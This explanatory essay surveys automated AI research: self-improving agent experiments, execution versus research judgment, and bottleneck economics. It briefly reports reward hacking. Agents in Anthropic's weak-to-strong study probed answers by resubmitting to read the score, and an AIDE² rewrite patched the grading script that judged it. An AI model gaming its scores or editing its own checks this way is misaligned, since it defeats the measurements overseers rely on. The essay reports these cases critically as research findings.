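The final agent equalled or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run, so the gains were real. But the outer loop used the engineers' own agent, which stayed the same for all eight days. The main run therefore shows a good, fixed improver at work. Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting point for the next. That meets the test of persistence, but the run doesn't show any gain in the ability to make improvements.

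### Evidence that the improver improved

To find out whether an improver has got better, researchers have to give the old and new versions the same system to improve, with the same budget and on problems that neither has seen. The version that produces the larger gain is the better improver. An improver's score on ordinary tasks is a poor substitute for this test. Luo and colleagues cite results from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent's own benchmark score correlated only weakly (0.27 to 0.44) with how well its modified descendants did. A score pooled over the descendants was a better predictor (0.63 to 0.78).

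Luo and colleagues turn this into two formal conditions. Write K₀ for what an improver knew before a series of repairs and K₁ for what it knows afterwards. Let J stand for how well a learner does after training under a procedure that the improver devised. The first condition is that the acquired knowledge makes the improver better on new failures:

J(improver with K₁) > J(improver with K₀)

The second concerns the next generation. The improver, using K₁, now revises itself. Its successor has to beat two rivals:

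J(successor made with K₁) > the larger of J(improver with K₁) and J(successor made with K₀)

If the revised improver beats the first rival, the revision made a difference. The second rival is a revision of the same improver made without the new knowledge. If it does equally well, the knowledge contributed nothing, and any competent rewrite would have worked as well. No robot study that Luo and colleagues reviewed has met either condition in a controlled experiment.

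Software experiments have come closer, because a program can easily check each result. "Darwin Gödel Machine" compares agents that modify themselves with a version in which the original agent made every modification. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the agents that modified themselves kept improving. This is good evidence that improving the agent that makes the modifications helped, though the experiment used the same benchmark to select and measure the agents. The changes did carry over to another benchmark and to other language models, which makes simple overfitting less likely.

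*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent can change only part of the procedure that turns it into the next agent. A hyperagent combines the part that does tasks and the part that modifies agents in a single program, and can edit both. In one experiment, hyperagents had to design rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. Another system, SpecRSI, trains its improver on the records of completed searches, then runs the old and new improvers on the same starting program.

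The most elaborate of these systems is MetaRSI, by Tan and colleagues, which can edit a model's training data, its weights and the code around it. A scheduler decides which of these to change and in what order. After each round, another agent, which itself never changes, revises how the scheduler decides. Srikanth and colleagues also ran a direct comparison on AIDE², which they call the ignition test. They compared the engineers' agent with the best agent from the first half of their run by having each drive the outer loop in three new runs of 50 steps.

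| Experiment | Measure | Improved improver | Comparison improver | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Median test score, five runs each | 0.372 | 0.213 (original) | Luo and colleagues |
| SpecRSI | Gain in percentage points | 6.9 | 5.7 (original) | Luo and colleagues |
| MetaRSI | Gain in points in the second round | 7.2 | 4.9 (not updated) | Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It* |
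| AIDE² | Mean final grade, three runs each | 0.780 | 0.782 (built by engineers) | Srikanth and colleagues |

Three of the four improved improvers did better, and AIDE² tied. AIDE² also had the hardest comparison, because it was measured against the product of two years of engineering instead of its own first version. It could still be much better than the starting agent, which Srikanth and colleagues didn't test in the outer loop. They call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would cost too much. The evidence for Hyperagents is stronger than the table shows, because the skill of improving carried over to an unrelated task. Researchers moved the evolved agents to a new field, the grading of olympiad-level mathematics, and stopped them from editing their improvement procedure any further. The evolved agents still raised the score by 0.630, while the original agent achieved no gain.

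Equal budgets are hard to arrange. Liu and colleagues note that two improvers can try the same number of candidates but use different amounts of computation and checking. MetaRSI's figures leave out the resources used to produce the better improver, and some of SpecRSI's comparisons involved unequal training budgets. Counting all of these resources could erase a small advantage. A company has to consider the total cost, because an improver that is a fifth better but costs twice as much to develop may never pay for itself.

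Something stays fixed in every one of these systems, usually the language model and the final judge. Luo and colleagues still count a system as recursive if past revisions change the part that produces revisions, even under a fixed outer rule. They seem right to reject the stricter standard that nothing may stay fixed. A fixed judge also makes the measurements believable. In the AIDE² run, one accepted rewrite included a patch for a grading script that had been crashing whenever a single test failed. The repair was legitimate, but it shows that the agent's code could affect its own grading.

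### Do the gains level off?

Few experiments have run for enough rounds to show whether gains continue or shrink. MetaRSI ran for five rounds. Liu and colleagues report that the version with the updated improver gained 26.2 points in total, about a quarter more than the 20.7 gained by the version without it, but each round added less than the one before in both versions. AIDE² found its seven improvements at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they continued until late in the run. Two further runs under the same rules produced only two and four improvements.

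Chen and colleagues describe a longer project in which a system called A-Evolve-Training ran the whole post-training process (the stages after pretraining) for a model with 30 billion parameters, in four rounds over several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the training runs and used the results to choose what to keep. Its final score of 0.86 put it eighth of roughly 4,000 entrants on a public leaderboard, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. The system detected that its internal test score was reaching record highs while the external score stood still. In response, it revised its own improvement procedure so that a suspiciously high internal score counted against a candidate. Nobody ran the old procedure alongside the new one, so how much the revision helped is unknown. People had also set the objective and the range of permitted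 changes.

Loops without an outside check do badly. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, language models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and the later versions mostly reworded the earlier ones. A single verification step in the third round restarted progress. But a loop with an outside check can still fail if the check measures the wrong thing. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated system that added and revised skills over 123 rounds. Its changes kept passing their tests, but it never completed the task they were meant for.

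Wu and colleagues conclude that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that none has shown reliably accelerating improvement. Gains may level off partly because of the tests, since a system close to full marks has little left to gain even if its improver has become much better. To find out whether the system has stopped improving or the test has become too easy, researchers would need to set harder tasks in each round and have the original improver attempt the same tasks for comparison.

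## Execution and judgment: which parts of AI research machines do

AlphaEvolve, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² all worked towards targets that people had chosen. AI companies similarly divide research work into execution and judgment. Execution means carrying out a research or engineering task that someone else has specified. Judgment, or research taste, means choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. AI systems now do much of the execution. People disagree about how much of the judgment they can do, and about how much the part they can't do matters.

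### From a specified task to a chosen goal

Much research work lies between execution and judgment. Anthropic illustrates this range with the tasks its staff take on as they gain experience. A new employee gets a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and must work out the method. The most senior staff choose the goals, such as what a team should build next quarter. The company says that in engineering, people still give Claude the goal but no longer need to give it the method.

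The middle step already requires some judgment, because anyone looking for a method has to decide what to try first and when to give up. "Judgment" therefore covers both the small choices a researcher makes many times a day and the rare choice of a whole project. AI systems are much better at the small choices.

Job titles are only a rough guide to who does which kind of work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, distinguishes research scientists, who think up hypotheses, design experiments and allocate compute, from research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and monitor runs. The two roles overlap at most companies. AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding.

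Epoch AI's task list is more precise. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI might take over one part much earlier than the other, and divided the work most finely around decisions that need taste, such as whether to scale up a training recipe. The list has six phases. Epoch AI doesn't label the phases as execution or judgment, so the last column here is only a rough guide.

| Phase | Work it covers | Execution or judgment |
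|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Judgment |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Mostly judgment, about methods |
| Build | Code and datasets | Mostly execution |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Mostly execution |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's work | Both; includes deciding which results to trust |
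| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Both |

Epoch AI also rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. It calls these ratings subjective. It warns that AI systems might one day make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, and a list based on human work would then miss most of what was happening.

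### How OpenAI's agents divide their work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's list to classify the output of the company's coding agents, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, and technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

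This fits the view that agents execute and people judge, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because planning takes few words. A decision to cancel a training run fits in one sentence, while the software for the run takes thousands of lines. AI researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed for an earlier study said that hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes a long time, but that both are crucial. Planning would probably be a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. The figure also covers only the agents' work. The agents' share of all planning would be more useful, but to calculate it, OpenAI would have to measure how much planning its staff do without agents.

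The company says its staff still set priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Other companies seem to work the same way. Kanke (2026) notes in *rTaste* that METR studied agents inside four frontier companies in early 2026 and found no sign that any company let agents set its research agenda or budget. But companies may keep these decisions for people out of caution, so these reports don't show what agents are capable of.

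### Doing a specified task

The clearest evidence on execution comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

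This is a fair comparison between models because the starting code and the checks stay the same, but it is weak evidence of how much faster a company can train its real models. As Anthropic points out, the possible gain depends on how wasteful the starting code is. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from production code, and AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, for example, shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. The human figure also reflects only about a working day's effort, and a person with a month might get much further. Still, success on this task is clearly defined, and Claude is far faster than a person at work like that.

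### Finding a method for a given goal

The best-known test of the middle step is the project from April 2026 in which Anthropic's agents devised their own experiments. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them a problem that stands in for a future one: how can people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves? A small, weak model labels training examples and gets some of them wrong. A stronger model learns from these labels and should end up better than its teacher. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

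gap recovered = (score reached − weak model's score) / (score after training on correct answers − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model could reach 80 with correct answers, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

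People chose the problem, built the scoring system and gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. This worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. The agents did well because they could easily test an idea and drop it, but they were much worse at predicting which ideas would work.

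The results didn't transfer reliably. One of two leading methods also worked on mathematics and coding data, while the other failed on coding. When the researchers applied one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. One was to change a single answer, resubmit and see from the score which answer was correct. People had to use judgment to notice that such results were worthless.

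A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. Agents were asked to train small models out of ten bad habits, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents never saw the test questions, and their winning methods also worked on a benchmark they didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. This closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The trial measured only the ten habits the agents were trying to fix, so it doesn't show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

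For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for one of seven of these habits. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison.

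They also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well, although human directions had helped the earlier agents. The later agents ran on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and began every run with a survey of published methods. When the researchers removed the survey from one run, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. This is only one run, but it suggests that the agents may still have depended on human ideas, which they now found in the literature.

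### How often people step in

Outside experiments, people often supervise agents as they work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. When it published these results, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

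An intervention doesn't always mean the agent showed poor judgment. Someone may step in because the agent is pursuing a hopeless approach, lacks access to a file, or because the person has just had a better idea. OpenAI's count combines all of these cases and leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may well include the open-ended work where judgment matters most. A more informative count would record why each person stepped in and whether the agent would have recovered alone.

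### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested the small judgments within a project more directly. Its researchers picked 129 moments from sessions between January and March 2026 in which staff had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the person had taken the work in an unhelpful direction. Various Claude models were given only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the person's choice or the model's was better. It rated the model's choice better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

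These figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because every one of the 129 moments was a human mistake. On another 127 moments, where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that both rates apply to Mythos Preview and that every moment in research belongs to one group or the other. Mythos Preview would then win more than half of all comparisons only if people went wrong at more than two thirds of these moments:

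0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p) > 0.50, so p > 0.68

The second set of moments also showed that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever Claude suggested. But the judge had the outcome of the human choice, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a different dead end. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since all the models were tested on the same moments.

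Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoided the problem of untried suggestions by carrying out every choice. They separated judgment from coding by giving each to a different model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, and a second model, the same in every run, writes all the code. There are eight research problems, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one chip. For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding model, at least two to a problem, and the best attempt at each problem became the human standard. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

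compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, to reach the same score

A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has risen more slowly, doubling about every fifteen months with no sign of acceleration.

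On these problems, the best model designs a series of experiments more efficiently than good human researchers do, helped by a clear score after every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of two Claude models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The models were also weak at deciding which results to trust. The strongest human participants first measured how much a score varies when nothing has changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

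### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

People who choose projects usually have to compare ideas that nobody has tried. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time, but only on pairs where they were confident and the scores were far apart. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed 53% of the time. When a model disagrees with one researcher, it may therefore be on a question where researchers also disagree with one another.

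Models also tend to judge research proposals too favourably. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real proposals to test whether 12 leading models could recognise unsound methods before anyone spent time on them. Kanke summarises the result as a strong bias towards approval.

In Kanke's own study, six models read seven recent papers on language models and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments in sets of five, ranking each set from most to least worth pursuing. A separate agent then ran every experiment. Three AI auditors judged whether each one was sound and valuable, and two other AI judges had already checked whether it was new. By these verdicts, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new, so the models had plenty of worthwhile ideas. Their rankings were less useful. A model's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random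 pick, but taking whichever experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. The study had no human participants, so it does not show whether researchers would have ranked the experiments better.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with whole research communities. The researchers gave six models the literature of four fields through 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how closely these matched the papers people published in 2026. Even human papers don't match one another closely, so the researchers used the overlap among those papers as the standard, and the models reached 18% of that level. The models often chose the same problems as people, but seldom the same concrete approaches. This casts some doubt on the idea that choosing the problem is the hardest step, although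 finding a popular topic is easier than choosing the one that will matter most.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether a low match meant that the models had good ideas people had missed, by asking experts to rate the proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. Proposals that resembled no human paper received the lowest ratings, so most of them were probably weaker. The test included some small, cheap models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and stronger ones might do better. People writing in 2026 also knew about developments that the frozen literature left out.

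### Is judgment a separate ability?

Some of this evidence suggests that models can be good at execution without having good judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at long practical tasks, yet they did little better than chance at comparing safety proposals. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models with only 8 billion parameters to predict which of two research ideas would do better. After training, these small models beat frontier models at this task, though the frontier models are far more capable in general. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than newer models did. That last result may be due more to the measure than to the models, because a good measure of taste should probably not favour the older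 ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn found the opposite. In their test, judgment improved along with general ability, and since December 2025 the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Separating judgment from coding made no clear difference. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 when it only chose the experiments and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

The two patterns are compatible if "judgment" names several abilities. Models' performance seems to depend most on how quickly and clearly they learn whether a choice was right. They do best when every choice soon produces a score, and less well when they have to build their own measure of success or rank ideas that they can't test. Nobody has properly tested them on choosing a research programme, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. People find that hard too, as the low agreement among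 safety researchers suggests. The line between execution and judgment is therefore likely to keep moving as more kinds of choices get quick and reliable scores. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in AI safety research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success.

### Does the human part matter most?

Anthropic raises the objection to its own evidence that AI is only a very capable assistant if people still choose the problems, because choosing them is the part that matters. It replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well.

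A finding by Jaffe and Sherburn partly supports the reply. They had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Most of the experts combined known methods, as did the better models. If ordinary progress consists of such combinations, AI systems can already contribute to much of it.

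But rare ideas can have large effects. Thousands of small improvements to language models were possible only because someone had invented the Transformer. If the gains from refining one design eventually run out, faster refinement only makes them run out sooner, and further progress then depends on a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the trend they measured may slow for this reason. In their model of AI progress, Cunningham and colleagues also allow that AI might become very good at some kinds of optimisation but not at every kind of improvement to algorithms, which would weaken the feedback loop.

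Small improvements also take judgment, because someone has to decide which to scale up. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. When AI makes ideas and code easy to produce, choosing among them becomes a larger part of the job.

Anthropic has two further answers. The first is its scenario in which progress compounds even though AI never acquires taste. That is plausible, but it assumes that directing ten times as much work doesn't take ten times as much attention. The second is that taste may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The results of Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan support this for predictions that published experiments can confirm or refute. Developers have much less data for training models to choose important problems, because few such choices have a clear outcome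 and the outcome often takes years to emerge.

Wen and colleagues ask whether automated research needs taste or just enough variety, since an agent that can try everything has little need to choose well. This works when each experiment takes little time and computing power. The agents that fixed bad habits in small models tried about 150 methods for each habit, with half an hour of training per method, or about three days in total on a single chip. If each attempt were a month-long training run on a large cluster, 150 attempts in a row would take more than twelve years. Because results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, someone still has to decide which methods to try in a large run, where a poor choice wastes far more computing power than in a small experiment.

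## How the slowest step limits the gain

If an AI company's agents write code twenty times as fast as its staff used to, its next model won't arrive twenty times sooner, because writing code was only part of the work. Computer designers have a formula for this. They call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run one step at a time. Suppose a share *p* of a job now runs *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

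total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the new duration as a fraction of the old one. A larger *s* shrinks only p/s, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p). The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same reasoning to AI research. When a company has automated 95% of the process, the remaining 5% can still limit its speed. By the formula, even if the automated part took no time, the whole process would be only 20 times as fast.

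### A worked example

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Execution takes 60% of the time, waiting for compute 25% and human judgment 15%. These shares are invented. The table shows what happens when various steps get faster.

| Change | Execution (weeks) | Waiting for compute (weeks) | Judgment (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 1× |
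| Execution 20 times faster | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.3× |
| Execution and judgment 20 times faster | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.5× |
| Execution and judgment take no time | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4× |
| Execution 20 times faster, waiting halved | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.05 | 3.3× |

Once execution is fast, halving the wait for chips helps almost as much as making judgment twenty times faster. A company in this position might gain more from buying chips than from developing an AI system with excellent research taste.

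Judgment's share of the project also grows from 15% to 35%, although nobody spends any longer on it. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, where "the tasks which are least automatable will take on a larger share" of effort and become the important bottlenecks. The company hasn't published figures on how its researchers' time has shifted.

### Why the shares don't stay fixed

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps follow one another and that speeding up one leaves the others alone. Neither assumption fits research well.

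People can reorganise their work to spend less time waiting. A researcher who directs several projects can work on one while another waits for results, and OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at the same time. In the example, each project would need only 1.8 weeks of the researcher's own time, so one person could finish a project every 1.8 weeks instead of every ten. But this works only if there are spare chips. Otherwise, starting more projects makes the queue longer. The agents also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement in which OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

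A team can also replace steps that need a scarce resource with steps that need less of it. If it is short of compute, it can plan its experiments more carefully, test on smaller models or have an agent rewrite the code so that each run needs less. It can also change what it works on. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the replacement work was as valuable. Finding a way around a bottleneck can be slow. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of India's drug industry in the 1990s, which avoided the bottlenecks of Western research by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes, but needed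 years to do it.

Finally, people take on new tasks because of AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on this, so the speed-up on this task is weak evidence of how much sooner the next model will be ready. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes two measures that differ in such cases. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The other is how much faster the staff would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. The first is usually higher, because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quick to do.

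### Weak links

Economists use a more general version of Amdahl's law. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), total output depends on many tasks, all of them essential:

output = (sum over tasks of (task output)^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are "weak links", meaning that if every task but one had infinite output, the total would equal the output of the remaining task. With σ = 1/2 and each task weighted by its share of the time, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. A lower σ makes the slowest task matter even more.

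Jones and Tonetti estimate from American data that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if existing machines had kept improving. Making machines faster at a fixed set of tasks soon helps very little. The estimate is rough, partly because they identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT.

They also simulate a future in which automation speeds up the production of ideas as well as goods. Growth accelerates, but it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. AI research takes place mostly on computers and could be automated faster than the economy as a whole, so these dates don't apply to it, but weak links might limit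 it in the same way. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, a standard calculation that a computer finishes almost instantly, but only after a person has chosen the matrix.

Weak links can also exist inside the product. Cunningham and colleagues consider a model whose training needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the compute and AI makes the improvable one ten times as efficient, training still needs 55% as much compute as before. Further improvements to that process can never bring the total below 50%. They expect AI to help most with parts that take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new network designs.

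### Can more labour make up for scarce chips?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can readily replace the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Research labour and compute could plausibly be either. More researchers, human or artificial, can design experiments better and choose among them more carefully. But they eventually have to test their ideas, which takes compute.

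Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that companies reveal how well compute replaces labour by how they respond to prices:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute and a company responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2. Any value above 1 means staff and compute are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58.

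They then measured research compute as the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs. Chips had become cheaper, but frontier models had grown so quickly that each such experiment cost more. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean perfect complements.

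If labour and compute are substitutes, AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If they are complements, adding AI researchers soon stops helping. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier, in which case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

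Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which result is right, and their data are weak. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, since it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated compute prices differently. The data also come from years when AI did little research, and the effects of hiring more people may not show what a thousandfold increase in labour would do.

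Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour in the experiment. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

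The gain from better software depends heavily on whether small experiments remain informative as frontier models grow. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but it is unclear whether they have to.

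### Improvements that need large training runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main innovations of that period and could explain less than a tenfold gain.

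They think most of the rest appears only at larger scales. They compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If this trend holds up to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, which was far less than the largest models used, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations they counted contribute 2.6 together. These factors multiply to about 3,360.

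A researcher who tests a new design on a small model could therefore miss its importance. Gundlach and colleagues even raise the possibility that some designs do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Agents limited to small-scale experiments could overlook the rare large improvements, though they would still find many minor ones, which seem to work about equally well at every scale. A company that stopped increasing its training compute would also miss some of the gains that existing ideas bring at larger scales.

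The main weakness is the extrapolation. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, and the total is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's trend. The analysis also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. It shows that small tests can understate an improvement, but it doesn't measure how often this would lead a company to reject a good one.

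### Review and compute as bottlenecks at AI companies

AI companies report bottlenecks in both human attention and compute. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that "code review has become a bottleneck". Only 16% of proposed changes received substantive comments, a share that rose to 54% after the company assigned teams of AI agents to review nearly every change. Anthropic was launching this reviewer as a product, so it had a commercial reason to stress the problem. A higher share of comments also doesn't show that code reaches the next model sooner. In a later test on past changes, an automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of Anthropic's Claude website. By June the company was describing the human bottleneck as one that will arise if people can't review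 code as fast as Claude writes it.

Agents have relieved another bottleneck at OpenAI, where researchers used to wait for colleagues to help with broken experiments. Attendance at several teams' regular help sessions fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI says compute is another limit, which may matter more as others ease. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company had also acquired much more compute since 2025, so the record can't be credited to agents alone.

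The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, gives the fullest public estimate of how much compute limits the gain. Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company put the effect on overall progress at less than a factor of two, because promising ideas still have to be tested at scale. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what staff reported.

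Redwood Research disputes that last figure. Its post estimates the speed of AI research as

research speed = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If staff work four times as fast and compute is unchanged, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which don't speed up, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress would require staff to work about 5.3 times as fast, far below 40 times.

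Much of the disagreement is about the exponent on labour. Anthropic's figure would fit Redwood's formula if that exponent were about 0.25 instead of 0.55. Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and nobody has measured it well. Redwood also doubts the fourfold figure and guesses that staff actually sped up by a factor of about 1.55. Both sides agree that progress speeds up by much less than the staff do.

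### Being in the loop and being the limit

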